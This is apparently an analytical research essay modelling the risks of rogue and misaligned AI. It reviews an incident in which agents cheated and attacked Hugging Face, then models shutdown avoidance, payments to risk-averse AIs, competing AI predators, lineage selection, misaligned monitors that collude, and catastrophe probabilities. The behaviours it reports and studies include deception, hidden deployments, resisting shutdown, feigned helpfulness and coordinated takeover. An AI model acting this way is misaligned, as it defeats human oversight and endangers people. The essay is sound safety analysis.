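The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. They couldn't question the unreleased model responsible for roughly 95% of it, and they needed AI to read most of the transcripts. A commenter on a forum copy of the *Brief independent investigation* noted that, in one case, this AI failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing beyond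 what the report notes.

ExploitGym was also unusually likely to produce cheating. Its agents were told to hack, and a commenter on the forum copy cites an estimate in the report that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into in the intended way. The attack is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. In other tests, the UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), but agents could have taken such actions to get higher scores or to escape.

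The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the one at Hugging Face and have the worst ones examined for the agents' "motives" and for how training and deployment produced them. One likely cause is that developers reward persistence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

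Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. After another jump of that size, for example in ambition and cooperation, she thinks agents might try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. In August 2026 she thought they would probably be capable of it within six months. One reader of her post suggested a simpler description, in which the system just tries very hard to finish its task and finds that hiding information helps.

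These views are compatible. An agent that only wanted to pass tests could have reason to set up a permanent hidden deployment if it expected the tests to continue. The attack is good evidence that training can produce agents that will break rules they understand, at great effort, for a small purpose. It is much weaker evidence about what later systems will want, because new training may give them different goals. A more capable AI might also hide any long-term plans it had, so finding only narrow motives would be less reassuring the more capable the AI was.

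### Would a short-sighted AI be safer?

If long-term plans are dangerous, developers might try to build AI that doesn't make them. In the example with 24 possible goals, suppose an AI that stays on must wait one period without reward before reaching the outcome it chooses, while shutdown takes effect at once. It then stays on only if the value of the best available outcome, multiplied by the discount factor δ, is greater than the value of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.8, it stays on for 18 of the 24 goals, with 0.6 for 12, and with 0.4 for 6. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, too, a higher discount factor meant that more of the goals compatible with training led to avoiding shutdown.

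Carlsmith adds that a short-sighted AI is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But people want help with long projects such as running factories, so he expects demand for far-sighted AI too. An AI might also tamper with whatever clock was used to set its time horizon.

Thompson warns that short-sighted AI "may backfire", because in his model an impatient AI that is strong enough to take everything does so. The disagreement is largely about how much power the AI already has. A weak AI that could spend 10 now on building up its strength and collect 100 in five years is less likely to do so if it is impatient. But impatience gives the AI in the zinc example, which can already tax people 30 tonnes a year, more reason to seize 100 now and get only 5 a year afterwards.

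| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs five years to become powerful | The reward is worth 59 today, so it seeks power | The reward is worth 3 today, so it doesn't |
| Can already take everything | Taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145, so it taxes | Taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105, so it steals |

An AI's short-sightedness protects people if the AI would have to work for years to become dangerous. It protects them much less if the AI could gain power quickly, because even a very impatient AI might give up 10 units of what it values today to get 100 next week. An AI could also have power without having sought it, for example if a government put it in charge of a payment system.

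Thompson is right about an AI that is already too strong for people to punish, is in no danger of losing them, and still needs them. But if its machines could work the mines nearly as profitably as people, even a patient AI would rob people, so making it short-sighted would leave them no worse off.

Short-sightedness has a different drawback in weaker AIs, because slow punishment doesn't deter them. Suppose a theft gains an AI 10 today and a court fines it 30 two years later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the fine counts as about 24 today, which is enough to deter the theft, but with a factor of 0.5 it counts as only 7.5. People could still control a short-sighted AI if they could cut off its computing within minutes, but fines and lawsuits would do little.

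Thompson cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley among those who favour short-term interests, but his criticism doesn't quite fit Thornley's proposal. Thornley wants AIs that have no preference about how long they run. Such an AI prefers one possible history to another only if both are equally long. It can still care a great deal about what happens in its tenth year if it runs for ten years, but it won't give up anything to make reaching that year more likely.

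*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares. An agent could make a game last longer by moving onto a particular square. The training rewarded agents for doing well for however long the game lasted, and for making every available length equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly. That is encouraging, but playing a board game is very different from the situation of a system that might lose its servers.

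It is also unclear how an agent like this would behave in Thompson's model. With the same zinc figures and no discounting, stealing brings in more than taxing if the AI runs for three years or less, but less if it runs for at least four. An AI that compared only histories of equal length would find stealing better for some lengths and taxing better for others, so the principle alone doesn't determine which it would do.

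### Paying an AI that is easily satisfied

Another proposal is to give AIs less reason to gamble on gaining enormous power. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) recommend training them so that each extra dollar or hour of computing is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. It could have any final goal, including making paperclips.

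Suppose instead that a misaligned AI cares only about how much of the universe it gets on average, and has an even chance of taking over all of it. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it peaceful. It probably wouldn't believe the offer, and if people did hand over that much, it would be well placed to take the rest.

Thornley and MacAskill want an AI's satisfaction with wealth *w*, in dollars, to look roughly like

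*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This rises quickly at first and never goes above 1. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and will have nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It does better by cooperating if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

and a payment of $394 is enough. That gives it 98% of all the satisfaction that any amount of wealth could bring. Spread over time, it comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure that people would pay, $81 would do.

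The payment gives the AI something to lose, as jobs did for the employed men in Milwaukee. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. But no payment will work if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, for example if it is 95% sure of victory and 90% sure of being paid. The proposal is therefore meant for earlier, less powerful AIs, which people could pay to reveal that they are misaligned or to help make later systems safe.

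An AI can also be too averse to risk. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10, the AI in the example cooperates. If the 0.01 in its formula were 1, it would steal the $10, because it would care almost entirely about getting something, however little. Thornley and MacAskill accept a wide range of values below 0.01. At 0.000001, an AI would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

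#### Whether training can produce such an AI

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train two Gemma and two Qwen language models to be risk-averse. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to one copy of each model. Then they trained another copy, which didn't have the description, to respond as the first copy would.

Researchers tested the models on hypothetical choices. In one, the model starts with $70,000 and can choose either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If it loses the gamble it chooses, it loses the whole $70,000. Many people would choose the gamble for $890,000, but the AI that Thornley and MacAskill describe would choose the one for $28,000 because it has a lower chance of losing.

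All four models made far more of these cautious choices when they were given the description. After training, the Gemma models did almost as well without it, but the Qwen models improved much less. The results were different when the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by putting the decision inside a longer task. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models then made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original kind of question. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question testing whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

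As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards on a separate questionnaire. This bears on Thompson's warning because a developer who trains an AI to be risk-averse might also make it short-sighted, which would be dangerous if the AI ever became powerful enough to plunder.

Choices about imaginary money are also very different from a real chance to rebel. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* points out that developers can train AI only in controlled settings and then have to hope that the behaviour survives outside them. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal admitted that he or she was not confident that risk aversion would carry over to very different situations if an AI were badly misaligned. A critic there objected that a cautious AI with secret plans might never take a deal. Admitting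 to misalignment is itself risky, since people might delete the AI instead of paying it.

#### Rogue AIs and wages

These deals are for AIs that people can still find and pay. A rogue AI running on stolen servers gets no wages. Risk aversion might still steer it away from attacking a government and towards small, safe thefts, but under Thornley and MacAskill's formula it would never have enough money to stop stealing, because the formula makes an AI treat each gamble the same way however rich it is. If it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success and nothing to lose, it would still want to after a million such thefts. The telescope keeper, with a fixed need and no worries about generators, would stop once it had covered its bills.

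Paying an AI also assumes that it wants something money can buy, and wants it fairly consistently. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, if they are coherent at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a scorer to accept their answers before their runs ended, so $394 would have been useless to them unless they could have used it to buy a passing score.

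## What changes when rogue AIs are many and permanent

An AI that alone controlled a port's payments could have good reason to skim from them for years. If nine AIs could get into the same accounts, each would have to expect the others to take whatever it left. The number of AIs also affects how much risk a society can tolerate, because a harm that one AI is very unlikely to cause this year may be close to certain with thousands of them over a century.

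### Sharing the same victims

Olson's bandit has his victims to himself and takes half of what they produce. Suppose instead that *n* predators rob the same people, whose output is

100(1 − *T*),

where *T* is the predators' combined take. By taking one more percentage point, a predator gains a hundredth of current output but loses its own share of the one unit by which output falls. It stops when its share equals the share that people keep. If the predators are all alike, each therefore takes 1/(*n* + 1), and together they take *n*/(*n* + 1).

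| Predators | Combined take | Output | Each collects | All collect together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The nine predators depend on people as much as the single one did, but they leave people far less. If they acted as one and took 50% between them, each would collect about 2.8 instead of 1. But if eight kept to that deal and the ninth raised its share to 28%, it would collect 7.7.

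Patient predators could enforce the deal by threatening to return to the higher take if anyone cheated. By the same arithmetic, two predators would need a discount factor of at least 0.53 for the threat to work, nine would need 0.74, and 99 would need 0.96. They would also have to detect cheating, which is hard when thieves are anonymous, and keep newcomers out. If an extra AI cost 0.01 a year to run, newcomers could cover their costs until there were 99 predators.

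Copies of a single AI might avoid this problem. If nine copies cared about the same goal and didn't mind which of them held the money, they would behave like one bandit and take 50%. In this respect, people might be better off with a thousand copies of one AI than with a thousand rival AIs, though the copies would also find it easier to cooperate against people.

In Thompson's model, rivals make people safer because each AI has its own territory and people can leave. If people could move freely, two AIs would each take less to attract the other's people, until both took very little. So nine AIs might take 90% of output if they can't keep each other out of their territories, or almost none if they can and people can move freely.

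Thompson's version could suit AIs that governed separate countries, but the shared-victims version suits software that can reach any bank account in the world. Some malicious software does defend a kind of territory. Mirai, for example, shut down rival programs on the devices it infected. But an AI that locks its rivals out of a person's camera doesn't stop them from emptying that person's bank account, and the victim can't escape them by moving somewhere else.

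The calculation is a poor guide to how much rogue AIs would steal. By the same calculation, the thousands of cybercriminals who already share the same victims should take nearly everything. They take only a small part of the world's output, because defences, police and their own limited skill stop them well short of the amount they would choose. The calculation shows only that we shouldn't expect much voluntary restraint when many thieves share the same victims.

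### Selling protection from other AIs

Competition can even make extortion more profitable. *The Market for Extortions* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2001) models rival gangs like those that operated in Moscow and St Petersburg in the early 1990s. In the model, a gang that reaches an unprotected firm charges it both for not robbing it now and for keeping other gangs away later. This protection is worth more when there are more gangs, but gangs then also waste more visits on firms that already have a protector.

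Let *m* be the number of gangs per firm. If each gang visits one firm at random in each of two equal periods, the chance that a firm gets at least one visit in a period is *p* = 1 − e^(−*m*). A gang's expected profit over both periods is

(*p*/*m*)(2*S* + *pD*),

where *S* is what it can steal in a visit and *D* is the damage that an attack does. Suppose *S* is $1,000 and *D* is $4,000. A gang with almost no competition expects to make $2,000. With one gang for every two firms it expects $2,800, and with three gangs for every firm it expects $1,800. Up to a point, each gang gains from having more rivals, and from those rivals being more violent. El Salvador's gangs, by contrast, collected more after they stopped fighting each other, so rivalry doesn't always pay.

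Mehlum and colleagues also let people in their model choose between honest business and extortion. Gangs disappear if the economy is very productive and persist if it is very poor. In between, the result depends on how many gangs per firm the economy starts with. In the example above, suppose an honest firm produces $5,300 in each period. If there are fewer than about 1.6 gangs per firm, business pays better and the gangs disappear. If there are more, extortion pays better and the number of gangs grows.

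A company might similarly pay one rogue AI to guard its servers against the rest. That AI would have little reason to help the police remove its rivals, since the company would be paying it for protection from them. However, it would have to be better or cheaper than the lawful AI that companies can already buy for defence, so rogue AIs could probably sell protection only where lawful defences were poor. Mehlum and colleagues suggest that governments could let gangs set up legal security firms, though they admit the idea may be naive.

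### Which AIs multiply

A permanent population also changes over time, because the AIs that copy themselves fastest become more common. This can happen even if no AI wants to reproduce.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when such competition would favour AIs that help people. They group AIs into *lineages*, sets of AIs with the same inherited tendencies, such as copies of one family of models. In each cycle of training and use, an AI can spend all its resources on making more copies or spend some on a service to people.

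Suppose one lineage spends 5% of its resources on public health each cycle. People become healthier and maintain data centres better, which benefits every AI. A rival lineage gets the same benefit without contributing, so it grows faster. If the two start at the same size, the helpful lineage is only about 8% as large as its rival after 50 cycles. Helping the host society may be good for AIs in general, but it doesn't help one lineage compete with another, just as a burglar gains no advantage over other burglars by sparing the city's economy.

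Helping people can benefit AIs if people specifically help the helpful ones in return. Lo and Zhao consider failures that hit a whole lineage at once, perhaps because all its copies share a flaw. People then choose which copies to restore. Suppose such a failure comes in 5% of cycles, helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, and people restore only the helpful copies. If AIs can't restore themselves, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its copies help. A lineage with no helpful copies grows faster at first, but the first failure wipes it out.

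More generally, if people offer restoration and no other reward, the share of helpful copies in the most successful lineage is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here *p* is now the chance of a failure, *c* is the cost of helping, and *s* is how often people judge an AI correctly. *h* is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

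In the example, *f* falls from 50% to 38% if people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 74% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, *f* falls to zero once AIs can restore themselves about 53% as well as people can. People can do better by also rewarding helpful AIs between failures. With 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of an AI's normal resources would be enough to favour a fully helpful lineage.

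Growth in the number of AIs can shrink the share that help, just as growing independence does, because people can restore only so many AIs. Suppose people judge perfectly and AIs start out a tenth as good at restoring themselves as people are at restoring them. Then about 40% of copies help. If the number of AIs rises fivefold while people's total capacity stays the same, each AI gets a fifth as much human help, and the helpful share falls to 2.5%. After a sixfold rise it is zero, even though no AI has become better at restoring itself.

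This is a much better plan for lawful AIs than for rogue ones. When the owner of a hacked server repairs it after a power cut, she also restores any AI hiding on it, whether or not that AI has ever helped anyone. She rewards good and bad AIs equally, so an AI gains nothing by being helpful. People may also neglect to judge lawful AIs, because judging takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao treat this as a problem of natural selection among humans, which is far too slow to matter in the next few decades. But a company can give in to the same temptation within a year, by buying the cheapest AI and leaving the checking to others.

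#### What full dependence prevents

If AIs can't restore themselves at all, the human population in Lo and Zhao's model never dies out, even when most AI activity harms people. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer AIs after each failure. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm, so people can recover. In one simulation, the AI population collapses, the human population recovers, and the AI population then starts to grow again.

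This supports the idea that dependence protects people, but the protection is weak. The model allows the population to be any number above zero, so even half a person would count as survival. The protection also works through repeated failures over long periods, whereas a pandemic could kill nearly everyone in weeks, before the AIs that depended on them failed.

Once AIs can restore themselves well enough to grow without people, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. The 52% figure depends on invented inputs, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

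### When AIs police each other

Mohseni considers a simpler contest. Aligned AIs leave people a share of resources, misaligned ones leave them nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned AIs spread if

σ*q* < *x*,

where *x* is the share that aligned AIs leave to people, *q* is the chance of catching a misaligned AI, and σ is the fraction of its resources that it then loses.

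Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to people, and monitors catch 80% of misaligned AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch. A misaligned AI then loses 40% on average, twice what an aligned AI gives up, so the misaligned ones die out.

But suppose the monitors come from the same AI population, and the misaligned ones never report anybody. When 40% of the population is misaligned, monitors catch only 48% of offenders, and the average loss is 24%. When 60% is misaligned, they catch 32%, and the loss is 16%, which is less than an aligned AI gives up. The tipping point is

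1 − *x*/(σ*q*₀) = 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5,

where *q*₀ is the chance of catching an offender when every monitor is aligned. Below 50%, misaligned AIs die out, and above it they take over. If they got better at hiding and *q*₀ fell to 0.5, the tipping point would drop to 20%. It would also drop if aligned AIs became more generous, because they would then grow more slowly. Byrnes had a similar worry about a society whose police officers would all take bribes. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population that they watch.

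Rogue AIs are hard to catch, but other handicaps may act as a penalty. If a rogue AI pays 50% more for untraceable servers, it gets a third less computing for its money. That loss is larger than the 20% that an aligned AI leaves to people in the example, so the rogue AI would grow more slowly than the aligned one even if nobody ever caught it. A rogue AI that stole its computing would avoid this cost.

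A few generous AIs might not make up for the rest. Mohseni points out that when several AIs care about people, each would prefer the others to give. Any that care too little keep all their resources and grow, until the generous ones no longer control enough to support people well.

### The case for a peaceful balance

These models may overstate how badly powerful rivals usually behave. Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* that misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

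Many of his examples come from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch more rodents near the monkeys. Humans could perhaps eradicate jellyfish, but swimming somewhere else is easier. He also mentions rival gangs, which often divide up a market because fighting to the end would hurt them more. Weak opponents can do a lot of damage when they are desperate, so a war tends to become more harmful the longer it lasts.

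Brennan-Marquez doesn't think greater ability alone would change this. It would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or trade with them.

That reply leaves out what the AI would gain from destroying people. Suppose people occupy land worth 50 to an AI, and it would use up resources worth 100 to destroy them or 10 to avoid them. The AI does better by avoiding them. Now suppose it becomes ten times as capable and needs only a tenth of the resources for either option. Destroying people would bring it a net gain of 40, while avoiding them would still use up 1. The resources needed for both options fell in the same proportion, but the AI's best choice changed because the land is still worth 50.

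The examples from nature are also a biased sample, since the species still around are the ones that others didn't wipe out. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that humans have unintentionally done great harm to rainforest species. But he could well be right that most encounters between people and misaligned AIs would end without disaster, as most encounters between people and criminals do. Whether that is good enough depends on how many encounters there are and how bad the exceptions could be.

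### How much crime to tolerate

A city could prevent most burglaries by putting a police officer outside every house, but the officers would cost far more than the burglaries. The economist Gary Becker turned this reasoning into a theory of law enforcement in 1968. *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa 1997) uses a version in which a government should keep adding police until another dollar of policing would prevent only a dollar of harm. Suppose the first $1 million of policing prevents $5 million of harm, the second prevents $2 million and the third only $800,000. The city should spend $2 million and put up with the crime that remains.

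Becker also noticed that catching offenders is expensive but fining them costs almost nothing. Society can therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. If the police catch one thief in ten, a fine of more than $10,000 deters a theft worth $1,000. This works badly against a rogue AI that owns little. If it has only $2,000, the police would have to catch it at least half the time to deter the same theft.

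Tougher enforcement can also backfire. Garoupa describes a criminal organisation that charges small criminals a fee and destroys the business of any who refuse to pay. When policing gets tougher, the small criminals earn less. If the organisation can't tell how much each of them earns, more of them may refuse to pay, and the organisation does more damage.

Lo and Zhao find a limit on penalties for AIs too. In their example, people restrict the copying of AIs they judge harmful, but misjudge one in ten. Being helpful reduces an AI's growth by 10%, and pretending to be helpful reduces it by 15%. Helpful AIs grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's copies. A weaker penalty favours openly selfish AIs, and a stronger one favours pretenders, because pretenders always fool the judges while helpful AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake. If escaping human control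 reduced an AI's growth by only 12%, any penalty above about 22% would favour the AIs that escaped, so harsh treatment could increase the number of rogue AIs.

A government can find a reasonable level of enforcement against ordinary harm by trial and error. If it hires too few police this year, burglaries rise, and it can hire more next year. A thousand rogue AIs that each stole $10,000 a year would cost society $10 million a year, which it could afford indefinitely.

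### Harm that happens only once

Trial and error doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills most people or permanently takes power from them. Suppose each of 1,000 rogue AIs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in any given year, independently of the others. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one is only an illustration. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(1,000 × 50) ≈ 0.39,

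or about 39%. In any single year it is only about 1%, so the population could look harmless for decades. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Rogue AIs | 1 in 100,000 each year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |

Needing people wouldn't stop a self-interested AI from taking such a risk. Suppose each AI expects to make $1 million from the host society over the rest of its existence and would lose it all in a catastrophe. A 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe costs it $10 on average, so it gains by taking the risk for anything over $10. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, much less than the figure American regulators use, the same risk costs humanity $80 billion on average.

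Becker's rule still gives an answer if a government counts that $80 billion. Getting rid of one such AI for a year would be worth that much, so the government should spend enormous sums before tolerating any of them. But it can no longer expect the best policy to leave a steady amount of crime that society can live with, as it reasonably can for burglary.

The government would learn little from a long period without a catastrophe. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 AIs are all harmless and a 10% chance that they all carry the 1 in 100,000 annual risk. After 50 years without a catastrophe, it should still think there is a 6% chance that they are dangerous, because even dangerous AIs would have about a 61% chance of causing no catastrophe in that time.

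A permanent population of rogue AIs would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually unless the yearly risk kept falling. If the 1,000 AIs stayed as dangerous as they were at the start, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 63% after a century and keep rising towards 100%. If better defences halved the yearly risk every decade, the total chance of a catastrophe would never exceed about 14%. For the risk to fall, the defences would have to improve faster than the AIs did.

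#### Copies that act alike

These figures hold only if each AI acts independently, and copies of the same model might not. If the 1,000 AIs were identical and always made the same decision, there would be one independent chance of catastrophe a year instead of 1,000, and the risk over 50 years would fall from 39% to 0.05%. This assumes that any one of them could cause the catastrophe alone.

Similarity among the AIs can also make the risk much higher. Suppose no AI could cause the catastrophe alone but 100 together could, and each of the 1,000 AIs has a 1% chance of trying in any year. If they decide independently, about ten try in an average year, and 100 will almost certainly never try in the same year. If they all decide alike, all 1,000 try together once a century on average, and the risk of catastrophe over 50 years is almost 40%.

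Real AIs would probably fall between these extremes. More than half, but not all, of the OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. That is much more agreement than independent decisions would produce. It suggests that people should worry more about what large groups of AIs could do together than about what each could do alone.

### A difference of kind or of degree

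Some human criminals would also cause a catastrophe if they could, as Aum Shinrikyo tried to do, but they have had very little success. If the world has had ten million serious criminals in each of the last 50 years, and none of them has caused a catastrophe on this scale, then the average chance that a criminal causes one in a given year is probably below 1 in 170 million. An AI with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year would be at least 1,700 times as dangerous as the average criminal.

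Even a gap that large is a difference of degree, and it would shrink if AIs were less capable. Many rogue AIs might never be able to do irreparable damage. A small model that spread through smart ovens and stole passwords would be a nuisance much like Mirai, and society could probably live with many of them. If each of 1,000 more capable AIs had a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the group would cause one every ten million years on average. By the earlier valuation, getting rid of one of these AIs would be worth about $800,000 a year, which is closer to what a government might spend on catching a dangerous criminal.

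It makes sense to call rogue AI *categorically* riskier than crime if two conditions hold. The first is that one AI, or a group acting together, could do harm that society couldn't recover from, and that the chance of this accumulates to a serious level within a few generations. The second is that people can't keep reducing that chance. Under these conditions, people couldn't manage rogue AI as they manage burglary, by holding it at a steady level. They would have to eliminate it, or at least remove the most dangerous AIs. Human criminals would belong in the same category if they met these conditions, for example if thousands of them could make a pandemic at home.

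The number of rogue AIs could be a misleading measure of the danger. Suppose 999 of them each have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and one more has a 1 in 100 chance. Together they have almost a 40% chance of causing one within 50 years. If the police removed 900 of the less dangerous ones, that figure would hardly change, but if they removed only the most dangerous one, it would fall to about 0.05%.
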